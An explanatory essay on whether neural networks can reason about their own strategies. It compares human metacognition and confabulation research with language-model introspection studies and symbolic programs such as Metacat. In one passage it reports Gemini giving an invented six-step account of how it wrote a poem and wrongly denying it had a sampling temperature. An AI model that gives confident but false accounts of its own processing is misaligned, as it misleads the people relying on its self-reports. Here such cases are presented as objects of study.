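# Can a neural network reason about its own strategies? Metacognition and the record of one's own thinking in humans and language models

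## What are metacognition, introspection and an explicit record of thinking?

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it for decades in people and animals, and researchers now look for it in language models, the neural networks that produce the text in systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

A student is multiplying 48 by 25 in her head. She works column by column and gets 1,100. That seems low, so she tries again and gets 1,300. The answers differ, so she knows something is wrong. She recalls that she used the same method and lost the carried digit both times. She switches methods, multiplying 48 by 100 and dividing by 4, and quickly gets 1,200.

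Four things happened there that are easy to confuse. The student noticed that the work was going badly, remembered the steps she had taken, could name her strategy (the procedure she was using to reach the answer, as distinct from the answer), and changed it. Any of these can happen without the others. People often feel lost without knowing which step went wrong. Someone can abandon a method out of irritation and be unable to say afterwards what it was, and someone else can describe a bad habit in detail and carry on with it. A shop till with a paper roll records every step of every sum, but nothing about how any of them went.

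### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell named metacognition in the 1970s, by analogy with "metalanguage", which is language about language. In 1979 he defined it broadly as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena, including memory, attention and problem-solving. Typical examples are noticing that one thing is harder to learn than another, or thinking that a supposed fact needs double-checking. This breadth complicates testing, because a settled belief ("I am bad at mental arithmetic") and a momentary alarm ("that can't be right") both qualify, and a system might well have one without the other.

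Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave metacognition a structure that experimenters could use. They split thinking into an object level, which does the work of remembering or multiplying, and a meta level, which holds a running model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level. Control is the flow back down, by which the meta level starts, continues or stops something at the object level. They compare the two to using a telephone handset, where monitoring is like listening and control is like speaking. The structure is deliberately asymmetric, because the object level has no model of the meta level. Two department chairmen discussing their departments would not fit it, since neither is above the other.

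Control provides no information about the thing it acts on, so a system with control but no monitoring cannot tell what state that thing is in. Nelson and Narens illustrate monitoring without control with a time traveller who can watch history but may not affect it.

Nelson and Narens's main case is a college student preparing for an exam. She sets a target for how well she needs to know each item, studies, and judges how well she knows it now. If the judgement falls short of the target, she gives the item more time and picks a strategy from what Nelson and Narens call a metacognitive library, which lists how quickly each strategy should help her memorize each kind of material. Then the cycle repeats. This account describes in detail how a person reasons about her own strategies, but it doesn't include a step-by-step record of her past thinking. The estimates in the library most likely come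 from memories of earlier attempts, but a vague sense that flash cards work for vocabulary would be enough.

The meta level can be wrong. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds. They propose to study introspective reports as a specialist in optics studies a telescope, distortions included, rather than accept them as an early astronomer accepted the view through one. Even an inaccurate judgement guides behaviour. In one experiment they describe, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall all of them, but then recalled 49%.

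### Introspection and confabulation

Introspection is forming a judgement about one's own current or recent mental or internal state in a way that depends on that state. When the student says "I lost the carried digit", she is introspecting if losing it is what led her to say so. If she says it because people usually lose the carried digit, she is applying a general theory of people to herself, even if she is correct. When such an account is false and she offers it sincerely because it seems plausible, it is confabulation, which psychologists have documented in ordinary people since at least the 1970s.

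Scholars have long disagreed about what introspection is. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) mentions some who tie it closely to consciousness and others who think it an elaborate illusion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) draws a distinction more useful for testing machines, between two families of theory. In the first, a mind knows its own states through second-order representations, which are representations about other representations. For example, "my answer was a guess" is a representation about the answer "1,200". In the second, people either infer their own states much as they infer anyone else's, or learn them by considering the world instead of the mind. For example, to find out whether they believe it will rain, they consider whether it will rain. A machine could meet the second standard far more easily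 than the first, and some of the disagreement over whether language models introspect is about which standard to apply.

### The claim and its two halves

A long-standing claim, in its strongest form, is that a standard neural network cannot reason about its own strategies because it maps inputs to outputs without keeping an explicit record of its thinking. On this view, people do keep such a record, a stored and readable trace of their steps, and later consult it to judge and change their strategies. The claim treats any text a network produces about its strategies as just more output. It doesn't apply to machines in general, since programmers can write software that keeps a trace of its own steps.

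Metacognition in humans is familiar from everyday experience. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) notes that as people consult what they know and weigh alternatives, they also observe themselves, inspecting and regulating these processes. This self-observation is monitoring, and it does not show that people write their thinking down.

Three kinds of evidence would count against the claim that human metacognition relies on a record of one's own thinking. People might describe their own methods wrongly in cases where a record would have corrected them. Strangers who knew only the situation might give the same descriptions as the people themselves. Or people might control their thinking well using cues that contain no steps, such as a feeling of familiarity. In that last case, humans would still have metacognition, but a record would not explain it, and the contrast with networks would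 need a different basis.

The argument about networks is that they keep no record of their thinking, so they have no self-knowledge, so they cannot reason about strategy. Any of these steps could fail. If a network stored a trace of its earlier computation, the first claim would be false, although the conclusion might still hold if the network never used the trace to judge a method. A network could also conceivably register that things are going badly without any trace of why, as the lost student does. Judging which of these is possible requires a rough understanding of what a network does.

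### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long arithmetic procedure. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it transforms an input. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The network computes in a stack of layers, each working on the results of those before it, and one run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

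The simplest kind of network to picture is a feed-forward classifier, which takes in an image and outputs a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two researchers looked inside AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and found early layers that detected edges and deeper layers that responded to more complex patterns. A feed-forward classifier carries no activations over from one image to the next, so the network half of the claim describes it very well.

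This description already fits a recurrent network less well. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a set of activations, its hidden state, from each word to the next. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman built a simple one and plotted the path of its hidden state as successive words arrived. The hidden state retains some information from earlier computation, but the network updates the same fixed-size set of numbers at every word, so it keeps only a running summary, without a list of the steps that led to it.

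Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own vector, a list of numbers known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. There are two sorts of layer, and they alternate. An attention layer brings in information from other tokens. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on the current token alone. Writing h for a token's residual stream, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out the two updates, in essence, like this:

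h ← h + Attention(h and the streams of all earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers that alternate attention and MLP blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token and selects a token. It adds that token to the text and runs another forward pass, which can reuse stored results from earlier tokens (the key-value cache).

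Attention matters most for the question of a record because it lets the network use, at one point in the text, what it computed at another. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. A head gives each available token a weight, which sets how much information to take from it, and also determines what information to copy. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. The head copies from the earlier token's residual stream, so the information can include the results of earlier layers' computation as well as the identity of the word.

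The plus signs in the two updates mean that each layer adds to the stream, so its contribution persists until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information in this way. The stream at any moment is only a sum, but different components can keep their contributions apart within it, because the stream in a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions and a single head often uses only 64 or 128 of them. "Inputs to outputs, with nothing kept" is therefore wrong as a description of a transformer's wiring. However, we can't tell from the wiring diagram whether the network keeps anything like a readable trace of its *steps*, or whether later computation ever treats it as one.

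### Why asking the model does not settle it

The obvious way to test whether a model can introspect is to ask it how it did something. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model described six steps, from brainstorming to a revision that included reading the poem aloud several times. It had not worked this way, because it could not read its output aloud and was not the type of model that works through a draft before replying. Parts of the account are more accurate if read generously, since the model mentioned choosing rhyming couplets and the rhymes in the opening lines did influence later ones. Still, by far the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating the many writers in its training text who explain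 how they write.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, argues more generally in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training data full of introspection gives a model "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents", whether or not it is one. A model's denials about itself are no more informative than its claims. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, it usually replied, wrongly, that it had no such setting. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A developer's choices about how a model responds can therefore hide an introspective ability.

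Lindsey sets four criteria for a self-report to count as introspection. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that outputs "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may simply have learned the sentence. Third, the influence must be internal, so the model can't just infer its state from reading its own earlier text. Fourth, the report must come from a metacognitive representation, which is second-order in the sense above. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The network could answer "I am thinking about love" without such a representation, by producing a stock opening followed by the word the stimulation favoured.

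Comșa and Shanahan do not require the third criterion, only that a causal process link the internal state to an accurate report. They therefore accept a case of introspection that Lindsey would exclude. Gemini 1.0 Pro was told that it had a sampling temperature and was asked to judge whether it was high or low. When the temperature was low, the model judged this correctly from the consistency of its recent responses. At a high temperature, the same prompt produced no accurate answer. The causal link exists in the low-temperature case because the temperature affected the responses on which the model based its judgement. But anyone who read the same text could have made the same judgement, so the model had no privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own states that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs could not have.

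Which side is right depends on the question. A public record is as good as a private one for changing a failing strategy. The student would have done better with pencil and paper, and she would still have been reasoning about her method. But text that anyone can read is weak evidence about whether a network has access to its own hidden computation.

Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is too weak a standard. Every computation in a language model runs on internal states, so a report can depend on them without involving anything special. A model that labels a film review as negative is also reading out its internal states, and no one calls that introspection. They want evidence of a second-order process that researchers can distinguish from the first-order work, which will require examining the model's internal organisation as well as its answers. Lindsey concedes not having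 shown second-order representations directly. After rerunning a year's worth of experiments on a wide range of models, Shiller (2026) calls the results so far "fairly messy" in *LLM Introspection*. All of these standards concern monitoring, so a model could meet every one of them and still have no way to act on what it had registered.

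## What does a program that records its own thinking look like?

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that keep an explicit record of their own steps. Their work separates having a record from being able to use it to change what the program does next, two things that the claim about neural networks conflates.

### From TEIRESIAS to McCarthy's journal

In 1977 Randall Davis and Bruce Buchanan described TEIRESIAS, a companion to the medical program MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections by chaining together if-then rules. A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN could use TEIRESIAS to trace its conclusion back through the rules that had produced it, find the rule that was wrong or missing, and correct or add it. TEIRESIAS also used meta-rules, which are explicit strategies for choosing which other rules to try first. The program could therefore apply strategic knowledge, but the doctor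 had to read the record of MYCIN's reasoning and decide what had gone wrong.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted a machine to contain its own critic. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he imagined dividing a brain into two parts. The A-brain deals with the outside world, and the B-brain deals only with the A-brain. The B-brain could be useful without understanding the A-brain's work, for example by stopping the A-brain when it kept repeating itself. Detecting repetition takes some memory of what has just happened, and Minsky thought that what people call consciousness has a lot to do with records of their recent thoughts.

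John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, approached the problem through logic. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) treated a program's self-consciousness as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. One ability he wanted for robots was "keeping a journal of physical and intellectual events" so that they could refer to their past beliefs and actions (quoted in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025). A robot that knew its own state of mind could also conclude that its memory did not settle a question and that it had to go and look. McCarthy wrote that some programs had components of this ability but none had all of it. In a revision he worked on until 2002, he still thought that no program had much introspective consciousness.

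### Copycat's trouble with the letter z

By then there was a program that kept a small record of its own thinking. It grew out of Copycat, which Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed to solve letter analogy puzzles such as "If abc becomes abd, what does xyz become?"

The natural rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but z has no successor in Copycat's alphabet, which does not wrap around to a. One answer is xyd, which replaces the last letter with d instead. A more elegant answer is wyz, which treats the two strings as mirror images. The string abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and runs forward, while xyz starts at the end and runs backward, so moving x back one letter corresponds to moving c forward one.

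In Copycat, small pieces of code called codelets build links and groups among the letters, acting partly at random and without a central planner. A number called the temperature measures how well organised the result is. When it is high, the codelets choose more randomly, and as it falls they favour the most promising structures. The program's activity changes the temperature, which in turn changes the activity. Marshall (2002), in *Metacat*, calls this "a very crude mechanism for self-watching". The program monitors and controls its activity this way but keeps no record of it, since one number cannot hold a history.

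That is not enough for z. Copycat tries to take the successor of z, fails, breaks some of its structures, and usually rebuilds the same ones and fails again. Marshall calls each failure a snag. In his doctoral dissertation, *Metacat*, Marshall (1999) reports an average of nine snags per run on this puzzle, and sometimes twenty or thirty. The 2002 paper, which draws on the dissertation, puts the worst runs at thirty or forty. Copycat gets out of this loop only when it happens to find something else. People tend to try a few times and then either change their approach or get bored.

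### What Metacat writes down

James Marshall's remedy was Metacat, an extension of Copycat with a Temporal Trace, a chronological record of the main events in a run. Marshall and Hofstadter (1996) originally wanted the program to be able to explain why one analogy was better than another, rather than to get unstuck. When they outlined the plan in *Beyond Copycat*, they said that improving its performance was not the focus.

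The trace records only a small part of a run. In one run on the xyz puzzle, Marshall counts 1,558 codelets but only twelve events in the trace. First the concept of identity becomes active, because the a and b in abc match those in abd. The program then groups abc and xyz as strings running in the same direction, forms the rule to replace the rightmost letter with its successor, and hits a snag. It forms a second rule, to replace the rightmost letter with d, and regroups both strings, but then it applies the first rule again and hits a second snag. Finally it forms a third rule, regroups xyz and answers xyd.

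According to the dissertation, the program always records snags, answers and its own interventions. It records other events only if their importance score is above a threshold, and Marshall defined the score separately for each type of event. A new group, for instance, scores higher if it spans a whole string, and a new rule scores higher if it is better than the existing rules. A change in a concept's activation scores higher if the change is large and the concept is abstract. Each entry also stores the time, the structures that existed then, and the active themes, which are labels for the ideas behind the current interpretation. For example, the theme "String-Position: identity" stands for the idea that letters in the same position correspond, so that a goes with x and c with z.

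### Detecting a rut and getting out of it

Codelets called Jootsers, named after Hofstadter's phrase "jumping out of the system", search the trace for repetition. They look for snags that involve the same structures, such as the letter z and the successor rule, and have overlapping themes. A Jootser becomes more likely to act as these snags accumulate.

It acts by clamping, or holding a theme's activation at a fixed level for a while. Activations run from −100 to +100. A positive clamp encourages codelets to build structures that fit the theme, and a negative clamp discourages them. In the xyz puzzle, a Jootser may clamp "String-Position: identity" at a strongly negative value. This makes pairing c with z less likely and pairing a with z more likely, which can lead to wyz. The program has no advance information that wyz is an answer, only a record of which ideas were active each time it failed.

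This means the program has to guess which theme is to blame. The harmless theme "Object-Type: identity", the idea that letters correspond to letters, is also active at every one of these snags. Marshall points out that suppressing it is less likely to help, but the trace does not mark which theme is responsible.

A second kind of codelet, the Progress-watcher, decides when to release a clamp. It waits until no important event has occurred for some time, then uses the structures that followed the clamp to estimate how much the clamp achieved. The trace includes clamps, so Jootsers can also detect when the program has been clamping the same themes to no effect. The program then gives up.

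Marshall describes a run in which Metacat gives up. The program is told that eqe becomes qeq and must work out what abbbc becomes. It forms two rules for the first change. The more abstract rule is to swap the letters, and the other is to change the three positions to q, e and q. Around step 1,100, Metacat tries the swapping rule on abbbc, which makes no sense with three different letters, and hits a snag. It then repeats the attempt for roughly 3,000 steps before a Jootser intervenes at step 4,280. The first clamp changes little. The second suppresses two opposite themes at once, so the program can build almost nothing while it lasts. At step 5,933, Metacat prints "this is getting boring, I can't think of anything else to try" and stops.

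By the time it hit the first snag, Metacat had already formed the other rule, which would have given qeeeq. The program preferred the swapping rule because it was more abstract, and the clamps affected how it matched up the strings, not that preference. So the monitoring worked, though slowly, but the control acted on the wrong part of the process. The multiplying student in the previous section also noticed that she kept failing, but she knew another method and could choose it.

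Metacat's parting message largely meets Lindsey's criteria for introspection. It is accurate, it depends on events inside the program, and the program represents those events in its trace. The boredom it expresses is only a matter of tone, since Marshall's *Metacat Home Page* describes a setting called Eliza mode that switches the commentary between chatty and neutral. A program can therefore give a well-grounded report about itself in words its author wrote in advance, and still be poor at acting on what it reports.

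### Did the records help?

Nolte and colleagues searched sixteen databases for architectures (programs meant to model all or much of a mind) that remember their own processing. They found about three dozen, including Metacat. The 101 reports on these programs describe many uses for such a memory, and some come closer than Metacat to reasoning about strategy.

SCADS, a 1998 model of how four- and five-year-olds discover better ways to add, is probably the clearest example of a program that records its own thinking. In 5% of runs it rearranges the steps of one of its procedures. It also uses traces of earlier runs to find and delete redundant steps, and if a variation is consistently more efficient, SCADS adds it to its repertoire. Another program, Meta-AQUA, reads short stories and records its reasoning as a graph of states and processes. When it misunderstands a story, it compares the graph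 with a library of failure patterns, each of which points to likely causes and a way of learning from the mistake. For example, if the situation was new, it looks for an existing explanation that it can generalise.

There is little evidence that the record itself improves performance. Only six of the architectures, about 17%, had a quantitative test of the same system with and without it. Five of the six did better with the record. One of these, a tutoring program, found suitable resources 98% of the time when it traced its memory events and 71% when it did not. The sixth, a version of ACT-R, a long-running model of human cognition, generally did worse when it drew on episodes of its past strategies, except on randomised or smaller versions of the problem. Nolte and colleagues found no study that compared one architecture's record with another's. Most tests took place in small artificial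 worlds, and the only experiment in the physical world involved a robot playing games about as complex as tic-tac-toe.

For some programs, comparing performance with and without the traces hardly makes sense. SCADS could not learn without its traces, so switching them off would show only that a program that can't learn performs badly. The argument for Metacat is that it can do things Copycat could not. That is a reasonable argument for a model of self-watching, but it doesn't show how often self-watching helps.

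The designers also made different choices about what to keep. Soar, another long-running architecture, can save the contents of its working memory at every cycle, but it leaves out its own acts of remembering because including them would make the record enormous. The BICA family keeps every experience, while Metacat keeps only the events that its rules treat as important. Nolte and colleagues complain that papers rarely explain how a program ranks events by importance, and they include Metacat in the complaint, although Marshall's dissertation does set out its rules. Marshall decided what kinds of event exist, which of them matter and what counts as a repetition, so Metacat's Jootsers could not detect a failure that didn't show up in those seven kinds of event.

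### Working out one's own rules from a record

A program might do better if it could discover its own methods instead of relying on a designer's list. Active logic, a family of formal systems in which reasoning takes time, is one approach. An agent that concludes P at time t stores "t : P", so its database is a dated history of its conclusions. *Incorporating Elements of a Processual Self into Active Logic* (Brody, Cox and Perlis, 2014) proposes storing more at each step, including a triple (R, A, P) of the rule applied, the premises and the conclusion.

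They describe an agent that searches its history and finds that whenever it held both "if P then Q" and P, it eventually added Q. It finds no counterexample and concludes that it has a rule for this inference, which logicians call modus ponens. It then considers a case where "if P then Q" is true and Q is false. If P were true, Q would also be true, which is a contradiction. P must therefore be false, and the agent adds this second pattern, modus tollens, to its rules.

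According to the claim about neural networks, this is very close to what a machine needs a record for. However, Brody and colleagues had not yet implemented it. They also note that an agent able to observe its own observations could draw infinitely many conclusions from a single moment, so the designer has to impose a cut-off. The agent learns its own rule much as a scientist would, by finding a regularity in behaviour. This is a good way to improve one's reasoning, but a poor example of privileged access, because anyone with a copy of the log could find the same regularity.

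*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that, by design, cannot inspect its own rules. The Common Model outlines the components of a human-like mind that several architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, have in common. Its central component is a working memory that holds the current situation and goals. On each cycle, procedural memory, which stores the agent's rules for how to act, selects one action that changes working memory. In the proposal, metacognition is ordinary reasoning about the agent's own processing, with no separate meta level, and it can use only information that has reached working memory.

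One proposal makes three additions to an agent's design. Each module gets a buffer in working memory that reports the module's state, such as a failed retrieval or low confidence. An episodic memory lets the agent recall earlier contents of working memory in order. The agent can also set up imagined situations in working memory, marked so that it does not confuse them with the real one.

Two of their examples show why the buffers differ from the episodic memory. In the first, an agent playing Wordle, a word-guessing game, retrieves "tripe". One buffer signals that the word is uncommon, and another signals that it is very familiar, although the agent recalls no particular memory of it. The agent reasons, without using any record of its steps, that a rare word could be so familiar only because it was a previous answer, and discards it. In the second example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers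 in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. When its instructor tells it to do better, it recalls the episode and finds that it kept returning to the same state. It then imagines finishing one item with others still waiting, and learns not to close the door. The robot needed both a record of its steps and the instructor's prompt to make this correction.

Laird and colleagues present these as illustrations and report no experiment. They acknowledge that restricting what the agent can inspect rules out complete self-knowledge. The restriction also keeps processing efficient and the design consistent with neural models of memory. Under it, an agent could have an excellent record of what it did and still have to infer the rules that made it do so.

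### Knowledge in a network and knowledge available to it

In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith centred an argument about neural networks on this gap between knowledge that is in a system and knowledge that is available to the system. A network trained on examples can become very good at a task. What it learns is stored in its weights and shapes every answer it gives, but the network cannot isolate a piece of that knowledge, examine it and use it for something else.

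Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that children first master a skill and then redescribe it in a more explicit form, even when nothing has gone wrong. Karmiloff-Smith had asked children to draw a house or a person that doesn't exist. Younger children, who could draw ordinary ones fluently, mostly changed the size or shape of parts or left parts out. Older children moved parts around and added parts from other kinds of things. They seemed able to treat their own drawing procedure as something made of separate pieces. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith held that a genuine thinker needs this kind of redescription and that ordinary networks of the time lacked it.

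Their objection is harder to answer than the complaint that networks keep no record. A log of every activation would answer that complaint, and a transformer does store much of its earlier computation. But the objection would still apply if the network could not interpret the log, because the log would then only be more knowledge in the system.

One reply is that a learner can use words to do the redescribing. Daniel Dennett, commenting on the paper, stressed labels, which give a learner something definite to remember and manipulate. Language models have plenty of labels, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. But the written reasoning may not match the computation behind it.

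Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, can also reply that one network's internal activity can serve as another network's input. In a 2007 simulation, Axel Cleeremans and colleagues trained one network to recognise digits and passed its internal activations to a second, which learned to bet high or low on whether the first was right. Marshall wrote a list of important events for Metacat, but here training determined which features of the activations mattered for the bet. However, the second network learned only to judge whether an answer was correct, and its bet contained no information about how the first network had reached that answer.

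## How accurately do people report their own thinking?

People readily explain how they reached an answer or why they chose one thing over another. If they did this by consulting an explicit record of their thinking, their explanations would usually be right, and more accurate than a stranger's guess. Psychologists have tested such explanations since the 1970s, separately from testing how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. The results depend heavily on what psychologists ask people to report and when.

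### Explanations a stranger could give

The best-known evidence against human self-knowledge appears in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they ran what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

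Position may not have been the real cause of the shoppers' choices. One commentary on Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) suggests that the shoppers worked from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed as good as the last. A shopper who did this could truthfully deny preferring the right-hand side. But the rule would have been her strategy, so a good account of her choice would have included it.

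In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Memorising a related pair doubled how often they gave the target answer (here the brand Tide), from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. So they remembered the pairs without knowing that the pairs had affected their answers.

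Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their own responses by working out what would plausibly cause them, using theories they share with the rest of their culture, rather than by remembering what they thought. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just be applying the theory that people enjoy parties when they like the guests, and the only private information he needs for this is that his worst enemies weren't there.

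On this account, people will be right about their own thinking when the shared theory happens to fit the case, and strangers will then be right too. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on a job applicant. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then judged how much each detail had affected each rating. Other participants, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. The women's correlation was only −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she was, and 0.11 for how flexible. The outsiders did about as badly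 on these three ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an outsider's. This is a strict test for privileged access, because two people can give the same answer for different reasons. If a driver says she stopped because the light changed, a stranger would say the same, but the driver may also remember seeing the light. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) likewise argues that similarity between participants' and observers' reports is a confounded test of access. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data also found clear signs that the women had some access to their own reasoning.

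We can't infer from these experiments how often people are wrong about what influences them in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also report that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

A record of one's thinking should also help a person notice when they have changed their mind. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students about busing children for racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed with each other into a discussion with a confederate who argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned them that they would check the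 answers. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along. Students who had not been through the discussion recalled their opinions accurately. So the students who changed their minds either had no usable record of their old opinion or lost it when they formed the new one.

### Reports made while thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report their thinking reliably if the experimenter asks for the right information soon enough. In their model, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and she can report these directly. Some of them pass into long-term memory, and she can later retrieve some of those, with occasional mix-ups. Anything she never attended to is in neither place, so if an experimenter asks about it, she has to infer an answer.

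Ericsson and Simon use mental arithmetic as an example. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might hold in mind the 7, the 3 she is carrying, the intermediate product 315, and finally 765, and she could report all of these. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report. They expect short-term memory to show thinking only in steps of about a second or two.

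Practice makes it harder for people to report their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which has been translated in advance into a form that runs much faster but no longer displays its intermediate results. An expert may therefore be able to say less about a method than a beginner can.

The model implies that experimenters should ask people to say what is going through their minds as they work, or to recall it immediately after a short task. They should ask about one particular problem rather than how people generally solve such problems, and avoid suggesting the answer. A person who volunteers that she was first trying to get X is much more likely to be remembering it than someone who says yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" Questions about motives, or about what someone would have done in other circumstances, invite people to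 theorise. Ericsson and Simon predict that thinking aloud will slow people down slightly without changing how they think, but that having to explain their thinking can change it.

Under good conditions, reports match behaviour closely. In a 1963 card-sorting experiment, participants stated their rule aloud on every trial, and they put the card where the rule required on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, saying a rule aloud may commit a person to following it. In a 1966 experiment, participants gave their reasons for placing each card, and the reasons fitted the placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Someone could invent a fitting reason afterwards, so consistency alone doesn't prove that a report comes from memory.

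Ericsson and Simon argue that most of the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review broke these rules. In one, a researcher gave participants a dummy pill and said it would produce the symptoms of fear. Participants then accepted more electric shock than average because they could attribute their symptoms to the pill. The researcher told them they had accepted more than average and asked why. One typical answer was that the participant used to build radios and had perhaps got used to shocks. But nobody had compared himself with the average participant while taking the shocks, so nobody could answer the question from memory.

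The two sides also interpret one experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when Maier pressed them. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Ericsson and Simon point to a rarely cited result, that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while the people who missed it described the solution as arriving all at once. This fits their model well, because a sudden recognition leaves no intermediate steps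 in short-term memory, but it doesn't explain why some people credited the wrong hint.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. They deny that people can observe the processes that produce those results. The intermediate results are enough to identify many strategies. If someone reports getting 315 and then adding 450, you know how she multiplied 17 by 45, even though she doesn't know how her memory produced the answer to 7 times 5. Causes such as the position of a stocking or a memorised word pair never appear as intermediate results, so even careful questioning would not recover them.

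Reports made while thinking can still be incomplete. People tend to stop talking when a problem gets hard, which is often when the experimenter most wants to hear from them. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a transcript of someone thinking aloud "is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

### Reasons for choices people never made

Asking quickly does not help much if the question is about reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

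Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. Even these figures are slightly too high, because anyone who catches one switch starts looking for others. Leaving out the trials after each person's first detection lowers them to about 8% and 20%. People noticed switches no more often when the two faces looked very different, but somewhat more often when they could take as long as they liked to choose.

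The explanations for the switched faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. Some could not have been true. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted the original choice and not the picture in the person's hand, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the picture looked solemn. Some trace of the real choice had survived in those cases, even though the person hadn't noticed the switch. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

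Hall (2010) found the same effect with tastes and smells. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. They raise the possibility that people's explanations of their real choices are also mostly confabulation, since the two kinds of explanation are so hard to tell apart. That doesn't follow directly, because a person might remember her reasons well when shown the picture she chose and make up reasons only when shown the other one. But the experiment establishes that people's confidence and fluency don't indicate whether an explanation is true.

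In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with one change. Each participant was again given three switched pictures. For two of them, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. For the third, the experimenter put the picture face down and used an interview technique meant to help people relive a specific moment. The experimenter asked what the participant had seen, heard and felt as the choice began, and brought her back to that moment whenever she started justifying her choice. After this interview, participants detected the switch in 80% of cases. Without it, they detected the switch about as rarely as participants in the original experiment.

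So people can retrieve much more about a recent choice than they normally do. But the guided participants recalled their choice while the picture lay face down, whereas the others began explaining with the wrong face in front of them. Someone who remembered the chosen face well could detect the switch even if her account of *why* she chose it was wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people's memory for their choices than about their knowledge of why they made them.

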